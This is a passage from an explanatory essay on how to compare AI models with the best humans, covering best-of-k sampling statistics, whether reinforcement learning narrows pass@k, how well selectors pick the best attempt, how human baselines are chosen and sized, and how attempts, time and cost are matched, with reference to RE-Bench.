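$$X_i = \mu + \sigma\left(\sqrt{r}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-r}\,Z_i\right)$$

where $Z_0$ is luck that all the attempts share, such as whether the model knows a useful method, and $Z_i$ is luck that affects only attempt *i*. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Choosing the best attempt exploits only the separate luck, so the expected best score is

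$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{1-r}\,m_k$$

A correlation of 0.75 halves the gain. In the example with a standard deviation of 5, the best of 100 attempts drops from 72.5 to 66.3, below the 90th human percentile. Getting back to 72.5 would take about two million attempts.

On a benchmark, *r* is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between questions rather than between attempts at the same question. It is 1 for the imaginary steady model described earlier, which never gains from repetition, and 0 for the erratic one. The 2.51 multiplier for predicting the best of 100 attempts therefore applies to the standard deviation between attempts at the same task, not to the standard deviation of a model's scores across the whole benchmark.

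Models repeat themselves on open-ended requests, although how much is disputed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses to each of 100 such requests from each of more than 70 models. They measured similarity by how closely the responses' vectors aligned, with 1 meaning the same direction. Across 25 leading models, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Pooling attempts from several models may therefore add less variety than one would hope.

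Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) challenge this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. The original study compared its pairs only with pairs of responses to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ. Schaeffer's team instead compared responses that expressed different ideas but answered the same request, and 20% to 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8. So a high score partly reflects a shared topic and format. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained. Neither team measured how alike people's answers would be.

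The critics still found a lot of repetition. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river, while 18.4% used the next most common comparison, a sculptor. They also found that different prompts reliably made responses more varied, so some of the repetition comes from how people ask.

Attempts with similar wording don't necessarily have correlated scores, because two nearly identical proofs can differ in one step that makes one of them wrong. Wording and scores are more closely linked in creative work, where an eightieth river metaphor is unlikely to be much more original than the first.

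### Does training narrow what a model can do?

Training can change how much the quality of a model's attempts varies, as well as their average quality. Many recent models learn to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training makes successful kinds of attempt more probable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the "base" models, which had not had this training, overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

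The researchers concluded that the training makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, without teaching it new reasoning. Lucky guesses could have produced the same pattern, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid steps.

It is unclear how common the crossover is. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, points out that the values of pass@*k* for neighbouring *k* come from the same attempts, so chance can easily make two curves cross. He therefore required statistical evidence of both an early lead and a later deficit. Of nine public models tested at the usual limits on answer length, only one qualified, narrowly, and it failed after correcting for multiple tests. The length limit mattered a great deal, because base models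 ramble and more of their answers get cut off. The same model showed no crossover at 8,000 tokens and a clear one at 32,000.

With the longer limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters did fall behind their base model, at somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. There was no clear evidence that two models with 7 billion parameters fell behind theirs. Yang also used reinforcement learning to train four versions of one small base model. All four fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained to imitate worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

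The late losses came from only 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve. On these, the trained model kept repeating one wrong answer. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@*k* can fall but dispute what it means. During training, the model typically attempts each problem about eight times. If one of those attempts succeeds, *p* is probably high enough that pass@256 is already close to 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256 much, but it still makes the model's answers less varied. In their experiment, increasing training from 5 to 20 passes through the problems raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256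 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but failed to solve a larger number that the base model had solved. The total can therefore fall even when a model gains new abilities. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no observed success, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that such problems provide no correct attempt to reinforce, and argues that training needs some outside structure to get started on them.

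Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates abilities by improving simple skills until the model can chain them together. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it completes all ten about once in a thousand attempts, so 256 attempts will probably all fail. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it succeeds 35% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but in practice it can now solve a problem it couldn't before.

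The newest papers haven't settled whether training that raises pass@1 has to lower pass@k at large k. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that when different strategies suit different problems, any update that raises pass@1 must lower success on some problem. That forces a crossover only if the losses reach the hardest problems. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) suggests that this kind of loss is partly avoidable. Replacing a small number of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices kept most of the gain in accuracy and gave a higher pass@256 than the trained model's.

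On balance, the narrowing is real in some small models but doesn't happen in general. The models studied are all open and modest in size, so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

Developers can also train for many attempts directly. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, weight each training example by how much a higher *p* would improve pass@*N*, where *N* is the planned number of attempts. When a model learns from correct answers, the weight is

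$$w = \frac{Np(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

For *N* = 64, a problem the model solves half the time has a weight of almost zero, while one it solves once in a thousand attempts has a weight of 0.97. Training with these weights raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6% and lowered pass@1 from 15.8% to 13.5%, compared with ordinary training on the same mathematics problems. The gain is better established than the loss, which is not much larger than the margin of error.

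In that experiment, the model learned only from final answers, without the reasoning behind them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model spreading its 64 guesses over more of the plausible answers, which would raise pass@64 without making it better at mathematics.

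## Can the best attempt be picked out?

The gains from repeated attempts described so far depend on perfect selection. If a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and only one is right, a user who can't tell which one it is has a 1% chance of picking it. A selector is whatever picks one attempt out of many, and real selectors range from nearly perfect to worse than choosing at random.

### Kinds of selector

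Formal proof checkers are the most reliable way to pick out a successful attempt. They verify every step of a proof written in a special computer language, so a mathematician can run a million attempts and keep whichever one passes. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't express the theorem the mathematician had in mind.

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones, so a wrong program passes if no test covers its mistake. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, had a model write five programs for each of nearly 1,000 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The public tests supplied with the problems matched the official verdict on 93% of the programs, while tests written by the model matched it on only 53%.

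Even running the programs doesn't always help much. In *Rethinking Neural Decompilation* (2026), Mächtle, Sriram and colleagues had models make 100 attempts to reconstruct each program's source code from its compiled form, then chose among the attempts by running them. On one benchmark, this gave 86.3% accuracy, where perfect selection would have given 86.8%. On another, with simpler programs, accuracy was 70.8%, barely better than choosing at random, where perfect selection would have given 92.7%. The researchers think the outputs of simple programs revealed too little about which attempt was right.

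Experimental measurements, such as whether a designed protein binds its target, are harder for a model to game than written judgements. But they are noisy, each one costs money, and what works in a test tube may not work in a patient.

A majority vote picks the most common final answer. It needs a program that can tell whether two answers are the same, which rules out essays and most designs. It also works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make the vote more likely to pick that wrong answer.

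According to *AutoPyVerifier* (2026), checkers built on language models cover more than checks that a computer can execute, but they make more mistakes. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a learned scoring model pairs of attempts at tasks in a computer terminal, one successful and one failed. The model scored the successful attempt higher about 73% to 78% of the time, depending on the method.

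Human judgement comes last because it is slow, expensive and inconsistent, but it may be the only way to pick out the best story or research proposal.

The order of the last three is only rough. On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, the AI choosers that Hu tested did two to three percentage points worse than a majority vote. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) found that their AI judges did much better than a vote on similar problems. The two teams used different models and different ways of judging, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

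### What a noisy selector costs

Suppose the quality of a model's attempts follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and the selector's scores have correlation *c* with quality. A correlation of 1 means perfect selection, and 0 means the scores are useless. If quality and scores are jointly normal, an attempt's quality is

$$Q = \mu + \sigma\left(cS + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,E\right)$$

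Here *S* is the selector's score, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *E* has the same mean and standard deviation, and stands for everything about quality that the selector can't detect. Choosing the highest of *k* scores gives an *S* of $m_k$ on average, the same multiplier as in the formula for perfect selection. *E* is independent of *S*, so it still averages 0 in the chosen attempt. The expected quality is therefore

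$$E[Q_{\text{chosen}}] = \mu + c\,\sigma\,m_k$$

The selector achieves a fraction *c* of the gain from perfect selection. If *c* = 0.5, the attempt it picks from 100 averages 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, about the same as the best of 6 attempts.

A selector with a correlation of 0.5 isn't especially bad, since it picks the better of two random attempts two times in three. But small improvements in the correlation help a lot. Raising *c* from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much as going from 100 attempts to more than 400.

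Judging each attempt several times can raise *c*. If every rating is the true quality plus independent random error, averaging four ratings raises *c* from 0.5 to 0.76. Sunkaraneni and colleagues proved a related result for comparisons between a useful attempt and a useless one. If a single comparison is right with probability $\tfrac12+s$, the majority of *r* independent comparisons is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2rs^2}$. With enough independent comparisons, any judge that is right more than half the time is therefore almost certain to pick the useful attempt.

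Repeating an evaluation helps less when the errors aren't independent. When Kwok and colleagues had their scoring model evaluate each pair 16 times, its accuracy rose only from 74.7% to 77.4%. Independent errors would have almost disappeared, so the model must have been making mostly the same mistakes each time. New information can help more than repetition. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues let an AI judge see the surrounding code as well as the proposed repairs, the judge captured 40% of the available gain instead of 24%, from the same set of repairs.

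### The winner's curse

The chosen attempt's score tends to overstate its quality, because an attempt can rank first because it is good or because the selector scored it too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

The model in the earlier example has scores with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5. If a selector sees only each attempt's true quality plus random error, and *c* is 0.5, the selector's scores have a standard deviation of 10. The selector's highest score out of 100 attempts averages about 85, which would beat 99% of the people in that example, but the chosen attempt's true quality averages only 66.3, which beats 86% of them.

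In this model, the top-scoring attempt's real lead over the mean is $c^2$ times its apparent lead, or a quarter of it here. The exaggeration grows with the number of attempts, because the top score rises faster than the quality of the attempt that earned it. Scoring the winner again with an independent method removes the bias.

### Over-optimisation

In the bell-curve model, extra attempts never lower the expected quality as long as *c* is positive. But Yano and colleagues showed that extra attempts can lower it when wrong answers have more variable ratings than right ones. Even a very small number of badly misjudged answers can be enough to lower it.

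Suppose a model answers correctly 10% of the time, and a scoring model rates every right answer above ordinary wrong ones. However, one answer in 1,000 is a wrong one that the scoring model rates above everything else. The chosen answer is right only if the *k* attempts include at least one right answer and none of these traps, which has probability

$$0.999^k - 0.899^k$$

The chance of selecting a correct answer is 10% with one attempt and 65% with ten. It peaks at about 95% with 44 attempts, then falls to 90% with 100, 37% with 1,000 and less than 1% with 5,000. Researchers call this decline over-optimisation. The scoring model misjudges only 0.1% of answers, so it would do very well on a test of average accuracy, but a large enough set of attempts will almost certainly include an answer it misjudges.

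Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) proved a general version in *Best-of-Majority*. On some problems, the loss from choosing the highest-rated of *N* attempts is at least proportional to $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ until it levels off, where *ε*² is the scoring model's mean squared error. This is a worst case, but accuracy also tended to fall in practice when they raised the number of attempts from 100 to 2,000 on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems.

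Their remedy is to discard rare answers and then choose the highest-rated of the rest. With 500 attempts at each problem in MATH-500, choosing the highest-rated answer overall gave 83.6% accuracy, and a majority vote gave 86.4%. Their method gave between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the cutoff for rarity. But it also discards correct answers that the model seldom finds, and finding those is a large part of the reason for making hundreds of attempts.

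### How much of the gain real selectors capture

Several recent studies measured the shortfall by comparing the chosen attempt with the best one available. In *LoHoSearch*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash questions that require long web searches, and picked the answer in which the model expressed the most confidence. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) used a vote that gave more weight to answers a scoring model rated highly. Sunkaraneni and colleagues had GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, attempt the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, and used AI judges to choose among its attempts. Hu tried several ways of choosing an answer on programming problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

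The last column shows how much of the possible improvement over a single attempt each selector captured.

| Study and task | Attempts | Selector | One attempt | Chosen attempt | Perfect selection | Gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunkaraneni and colleagues, software repair | 8 | AI judges | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |
| Hu, programming | 5 | Public tests | 72.3% | 80.5% | 84.1% | 69% |
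| Zhao and colleagues, web search | 16 | Model's confidence | 9.3% | 24.6% | 38.3% | 53% |
| Yue and Qu, geometry | 16 | Weighted vote | 24.2% | 38.0% | 68.9% | 31% |
| Hu, science questions | 5 | AI chooser | 47.6% | 46.0% | 50.7% | Below zero |

The web search result is surprisingly good given how badly the model judged its own chances of being right, with a calibration error of 48%. A selector only has to rank answers to the same question, so a model that is overconfident about everything can still be useful if it is more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones.

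*ScaleDiag* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had to click on the right part of a screenshot, given an instruction. Perfect selection from eight attempts would have raised accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points over a single attempt, depending on the model. Choosing the click closest to all the others achieved almost none of this gain, changing accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points. When the first attempt was wrong, the right location often appeared only once or twice among the eight, so a method based on agreement usually rejected it.

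Yue and Qu's geometry results show the same difficulty. The weighted vote chose the right answer 76% of the time when it appeared three or more times in 16 attempts, 14% when it appeared twice, and 5% when it appeared once. Going from 8 to 16 attempts raised pass@*k* from 60.3% to 68.9%, but raised the accuracy of the chosen answer only from 37.9% to 38.0%, because most of the newly solved problems had only one correct attempt and the vote did not choose it.

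Some of the apparent gain may not be real. Yue and Qu asked GPT-5.4 to check the reasoning behind 195 right answers, without telling it which answers were right, and it found only 12 properly supported. It may have been too strict, since about 12% of its objections involved facts about the diagram that the text didn't settle. Still, pass@*k* on a test that checks only final answers can include many lucky guesses.

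The software repairs show that a selector can close most of the gap without a perfect checker. AI critics first voted on whether each repair worked. A judge then compared the remaining repairs in pairs, and a repair won only if the judge preferred it in both orders of presentation, so a bias toward whichever came first couldn't decide the result. None of the judges saw the hidden tests that determined success. Among the tasks the system still failed, 89% had no working repair in the set, so a better selector could have rescued only the other 11%. The 67.0% figure comes from a separate run, so the 78% in the table is approximate. The same team's selector also captured 85% of the possible gain on MATH problems, raising accuracy from 48.8% to 71.2%, compared with 75.0% for perfect selection.

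On the science questions, the AI chooser did more harm than good. Hu found that the first attempt was right in 283 of 594 cases, and that one of the other four attempts was right in only 18 more. The chooser replaced a wrong first answer with a right one in 5 of those 18 cases, but it replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 15 others. In 88% of cases, all five answers were identical. On the programming problems, by contrast, selecting with the public tests corrected 235 wrong first attempts and spoiled no right ones. Hu warns that those tests partly reveal the official verdict, so a programmer without them should expect a smaller gain.

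### Choosing among research ideas

A research idea has no answer key, and judging it properly means carrying it out. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the best-known comparison of human and AI ideas in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, to write ideas and to review both kinds without knowing which were which.

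The AI system generated about 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct. If the repeats add nothing, the gain from perfectly selecting the best idea falls from about 3.6 standard deviations to 2.7. A model then ranked the ideas by comparing them in pairs. Reviewers rated the AI ideas as slightly less feasible than the human ones but more novel, and the difference in novelty was statistically significant.

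The same researchers then tested whether those ratings predicted good research, in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). They had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and write a short paper on it. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The ratings of AI ideas fell significantly more than those of human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

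The winner's curse may explain part of the fall. A ranking model had selected the AI ideas from thousands by how good they looked on paper, while the human ideas had not been selected this way. If the same superficial features raised scores from both the ranking model and the first reviewers, the first ratings would have been more inflated for the AI ideas. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of ideas from today's models, but choosing among ideas is still a problem. Carrying out all 200 distinct ideas on a single topic, at 100 hours each, would take one person about ten years of full-time work.

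## Which people represent the top of human performance?

A claim that a model has reached the top 1% is meaningless without a reference population, the group of people whose scores set the percentiles. The United States has roughly 1.3 million lawyers among about 270 million adults. If every lawyer outscored every non-lawyer on a law exam, even the lowest-scoring lawyer would be in the top 0.5% of adults.

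GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam depends heavily on which test takers it is compared with. OpenAI announced in 2023 that the model had scored around the top 10% on the exam that most US states use to license lawyers. That estimate relied on the February sitting, which attracts many people who failed the previous July. A later estimate put the same score at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates and the 48th of those who passed. On the essays alone, GPT-4 was at about the 15th percentile of those who passed.

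For general abilities such as memory and attention, Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school diploma. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, would use the whole world's population. They rate a question's difficulty by the share of humanity, *p*, that could answer it:

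$$L = -\log_B p$$

If the base *B* is 10, a question that one person in 100 could answer is at level 2, and one that one person in 1,000 could answer is at level 3. Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so the researchers give a language model the results of existing tests, such as the PISA tests of schoolchildren, along with a description of who took them, and ask it to estimate the success rate for the whole world. They checked the method by predicting a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the best version made only small errors. The top of the scale is harder to check, because school tests contain few questions that only one person in 10,000 could answer.

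For specialist skills, even a typical professional may be the wrong comparison. The Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, gave virologists questions in their own specialties, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, which METR, a group that evaluates AI models, describes as outperforming 94% of the experts. The average makes the experts sound poor because the questions were very hard, and the percentile makes o3 sound masterful even though it got more than half of the questions wrong. About one expert in 17 did at least as well as o3, so the experts' average is a bad guide to the best of them.

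The best person alive is an even higher standard, but for most tasks nobody knows who that is. Chess is unusual because its players compete constantly and have public ratings. Virologists and accountants have no such ranking, so researchers have to infer the best human performance from the people they can recruit.

### What a small sample says about the top

Suppose researchers choose *n* people at random, and let each person's rank be the share of the population that they outperform. As with the best of many attempts, the best of the *n* ranks below *u* with probability $u^n$, so the best person's average rank is

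$$\int_0^1 u \cdot n u^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

The chance that the sample includes anyone from the top 1% is $1-0.99^n$.

| People tested | Average percentile of the best | Chance of including someone from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67th | 2% |
| 5 | 83rd | 5% |
| 12 | 92nd | 11% |
| 24 | 96th | 21% |
| 100 | 99th | 63% |
| 300 | 99.7th | 95% |

Individual groups can differ a lot from these averages. The best of five people has a 5% chance of being below the 55th percentile. The figures also apply only to random recruitment, but the best people in a field may be too busy to take part, or a well-connected researcher may seek them out.

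The number of people who attempted each task matters more than the total number recruited. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its human baseline is the best attempt at each task, but it reports only that at least two people attempted each one. If the 24 researchers divided evenly among the eight tasks, three attempted each one, and the best of three is on average at the 75th percentile of this very strong group. Beating that is much less impressive than beating the best of 24.

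Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, drew a conclusion about the top 5% of people from a sample of five. They adapted a detective board game in which the player reads clues one location at a time and answers questions such as how the victim died. The human players were computer science undergraduates at University College London. Each answer earned 0 to 3 points, and the overall score, based on 37 questions in 11 cases, gave extra credit for solving a case early. The students averaged 1.43, the best student scored 1.80, and GPT-5 scored 2.10.

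The researchers assumed that human scores follow a bell curve and estimated that GPT-5 was at the 98th percentile, which they called expert level. But "expert" here means the 95th percentile of a curve fitted to the scores of only five students. Their 95% confidence interval ran from the 86th percentile to the 100th. They place the best models in about the top 5% in the abstract, but use the more cautious figure of the top 14% in the conclusion.

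Even if scores follow a bell curve, five people are too few to estimate its centre or width precisely. The standard correction, a t-distribution, lowers the chance that GPT-5 would beat a sixth student from 98% to about 92%. Without assuming a bell curve, we can still say that a sixth student has a one-in-six chance of being the best of the six, but we can't infer from the first five scores how high that student might score.

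### How far ahead are the best people?

Researchers disagree about whether human performance follows a bell curve. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) studied 198 samples containing 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and concluded that performance usually doesn't follow one. They counted professors' journal publications, entertainers' awards and nominations, politicians' re-elections, and athletes' scores and wins, according to SHRM, a US association for human resources professionals. In all of these fields, a power law fitted better than a bell curve.

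Under a power law, the share of people who perform above a level *x* falls in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$. If *α* is 2, someone who is one in 10,000 performs ten times as well as someone who is one in 100. On a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, those two people would score 106 and 85. The best of 1,000 people typically leads the second best by about 3% on that bell curve and by about 41% under this power law.

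Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the choice of measures may have produced the most extreme results. They set out seven criteria that a measure must meet before it can be used to draw conclusions about how performance is distributed. For example, it must reflect people's behaviour, combine many instances of it, and include the full range of performers. Awards and wins do badly by these criteria. A sprinter who is consistently a hundredth of a second faster than her rivals may win most of her races, so the wins are very unequal even though the running times are nearly the same. Counting publications only among professors who have published leaves out everyone at the bottom.

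A model that has passed the 99th percentile of a profession has nearly caught up with its best members if Beck and colleagues are right, but could be producing a tenth of what the best people do if O'Boyle and Aguinis are right. In that case, a sample of 24 would probably have missed the gap.

A person's results can be extraordinary even when no single step of their work looks extraordinary, because small advantages can multiply. Someone who is 20% better than average at each of eight steps in a project achieves 4.3 times the average result if the effects of the steps multiply. A test of separate skills can therefore rate a model level with the best people even when the people's finished work is far better. A benchmark with a maximum score makes this worse, since someone ten times as productive as a person who scores 95% can still score only 100%.

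### Luck and effort

Even a very skilled person's top score is partly luck. Suppose people's scores on two versions of a test correlate at 0.7. The top scorer among 24 people would be expected to score about 1.95 standard deviations above average on the first version but only 1.36 above on the second, around the 91st percentile. Luck makes the best person in a sample look too good, while a small sample leaves out more skilled people. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

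Testing the top scorers again on new tasks removes the luck that inflated their first scores. The persuasion researchers did this with the top performers from their tournament. With only one round of testing, the average of the top 10% is a safer measure than the single highest score, though luck inflates it somewhat too.

A low human score can also mean that people didn't try hard. In the detective game, students who took 75 minutes per case scored about 0.60 points higher on average than those who took 50. That gap is almost as large as GPT-5's 0.67-point lead over the average student. Leelawat and Griffin couldn't tell whether the extra time helped or whether the better players took longer, and with five players the pattern is weak evidence either way.

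They paid the students by the hour, so there was no reason to rush, and doubled the pay of whoever scored highest on each case. They later thought this prize might have discouraged anyone who didn't expect to win, and that a more gradual reward might have kept everyone trying. *TasteVal* paid its experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before they started. That probably gives a better picture of what a specialist can do, because few people tackle a research problem without reading about it first.

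### Should a group count as the human best?

Whether AI or humans come out ahead can depend on which people represent the top of human performance. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) used a test that shows photographs of people's eyes and asks which of four words best describes each person's state of mind. The average score for 17,680 people was 71%, while GPT-4o averaged 90% over 100 runs. GPT-4o was also ahead at every percentile checked, from the 3rd to the 97th. However, at least one person got all 36 photographs right, while GPT-4o's best run scored 97%.

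People outperformed GPT-4o once the researchers pooled the answers. They formed groups of 5 to 90 people or GPT-4o runs and took each group's most common answer. On the older test, estimated accuracy was 99.8% for human groups and 95.9% for GPT-4o groups. On a newer test with more racially diverse faces, it was 96.0% and 92.4%. The fitted curves imply that human groups overtake GPT-4o groups of the same size at fewer than five members on the older test and at about eight on the newer one.

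People make different mistakes, so a vote cancels many of them out, whereas GPT-4o tends to make the same mistakes on every run. The older test also favours crowds. It includes only photographs for which at least half of a trial group chose the intended word, so a large group's most common answer is almost certain to match the answer key.

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used the average ratings of 555 Americans as the correct answers. The participants rated how appropriate it is to do things like laugh at a job interview or read in church. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the averages than any individual's own ratings were.

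But the people were giving their own opinions, not predicting the average. The researchers argue that an opinion about what is appropriate is partly an estimate of what others think, which is plausible but doesn't make the tasks the same. GPT-4.5 also had the benefit of averaging five answers to each question. When the researchers rounded its predictions to whole numbers, like the people's ratings, it still beat 553 of the 555 people. No model could have beaten the whole group, because the group's average was correct by definition.

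A group is a fair standard if a group would otherwise do the work. If a patient would normally see one doctor, the model should be compared with one doctor. A fair test would also let the model pool its answers, perhaps with those of different models. A group's score also depends on how it combines its answers. The pooled human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2 assumes that the right answer is always picked from those the members gave, which is like perfect selection among a model's answers. A real group would have to work out which member was right.

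### Standards for human baselines

In 2025, Wei and colleagues reviewed the human baselines used in AI evaluations and published a checklist for reporting them. According to Romero and colleagues, the faults the review found included small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, different test questions for people and models, and no measure of uncertainty.

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people who took the test. Only one report mentioned a time limit.

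The missing details can change who wins. Kang and colleagues tested 153 people and 20 models on questions from ten of these benchmarks. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, 13 of the models beat them. When people read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked, only 6 did. On V\*, a benchmark that asks about small details in large images, the original report gave a human score of 98.95%. Participants in the new study scored only 60.6% under the easiest conditions, perhaps because they couldn't make out the details on a screen of fixed size.

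Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first, letting them take their time, and using the same questions, answer options and scoring for people and models. If a task depends on fine detail, people should be able to zoom in. The researchers stress that even human scores measured this way are a standard point of comparison rather than the limit of human ability.

After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for reporting tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. Under the standard, a developer that uses a human baseline should report who the people were, how it recruited them and got them to perform well, statistics on their performance, and any differences between their test and the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison.

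*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 against this standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet it with a baseline of five undergraduates if the report described them properly.

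## How should attempts, time and money be matched?

A model can attempt a task a thousand times while a person attempts it once, and no single number of model attempts (*k*) makes the comparison fair. Researchers can match attempts, hours or dollars, but matching one usually leaves the others very unequal.

Suppose a specialist spends eight hours on a task and charges $100 an hour. A model takes 15 minutes and costs $2 per attempt, and the specialist would need half an hour, or $50, to check each of its attempts. The table shows how many attempts the model gets under each rule for one attempt by the specialist. The gain is how far the model's best attempt is expected to score above its average one, in standard deviations, if scores follow a bell curve and the best attempt is always picked.

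| What the rule holds equal | Model's attempts | Gain | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1 | 0 | Who does better on a single try? |
| Elapsed time, with one copy of the model | 32 | 2.1 | Who has the better result at the deadline? |
| Cost of making the attempts | 400 | 3.0 | Who produces the better work for the money? |
| Whatever each side would really use, here $800 including checking | 15 | 1.7 | What would a buyer get by switching to the model? |

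The amount of work in an attempt varies, so allowing equal attempts is a less natural rule than it looks. A person may spend eight hours on a single attempt, trying several approaches and abandoning most of them. Allowing equal elapsed time hardly limits a model, because its owner can run many copies at once. A hundred copies would make 3,200 attempts in the specialist's eight hours.

Under the real-use rule, the cost of checking matters far more than the price of the model. If the model's price halved, the buyer could still afford only 15 attempts, but a free and reliable checking program would raise the number to 400. The rule also lets people use their usual tools, which now often include AI.

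### RE-Bench and the two-hour lead

In 2024, Wijk and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench, the founding study of how budgets affect whether humans or AI agents perform better. Its seven environments are open-ended problems in machine learning research, such as making a piece of code run faster. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts and compared them with attempts by agents built on the leading models of the time. In each environment, both sides had the same total working time, which they could divide among several attempts, and only the best attempt counted.

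With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours.

These totals add up the working time of all attempts, so they aren't elapsed time. For humans, 32 hours meant the best of four eight-hour attempts, not one person working for most of a week. An agent could split the same 32 hours into 64 half-hour attempts and, if they all ran at once, finish in half an hour.

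Splitting the budget explains most of the pattern. If a total budget *T* goes to attempts of length *t*, the expected best score is about

$$\mu(t) + \sigma(t)\,m_{T/t}$$

where *μ*(*t*) and *σ*(*t*) are the mean and standard deviation of attempts of that length, and $m_{T/t}$ is the same bell-curve multiplier as before. Longer attempts raise the mean for as long as the agent keeps improving, while shorter ones allow more fresh starts. The agents of 2024 tended to make quick progress and then stall, so many short attempts served them better than one long one. But once the mean has stopped rising, extra time helps only through the multiplier, which grows very slowly.

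Invented numbers can reproduce METR's result quite closely. Suppose an agent's half-hour attempts average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Experts average only 0.1 after two hours, because they are still reading the instructions and getting the code to run. After eight hours they average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

| Total hours | Agent's attempts | Agent's best score | Human attempts | Human score |
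|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.41 | 1, unfinished | 0.10 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.60 |
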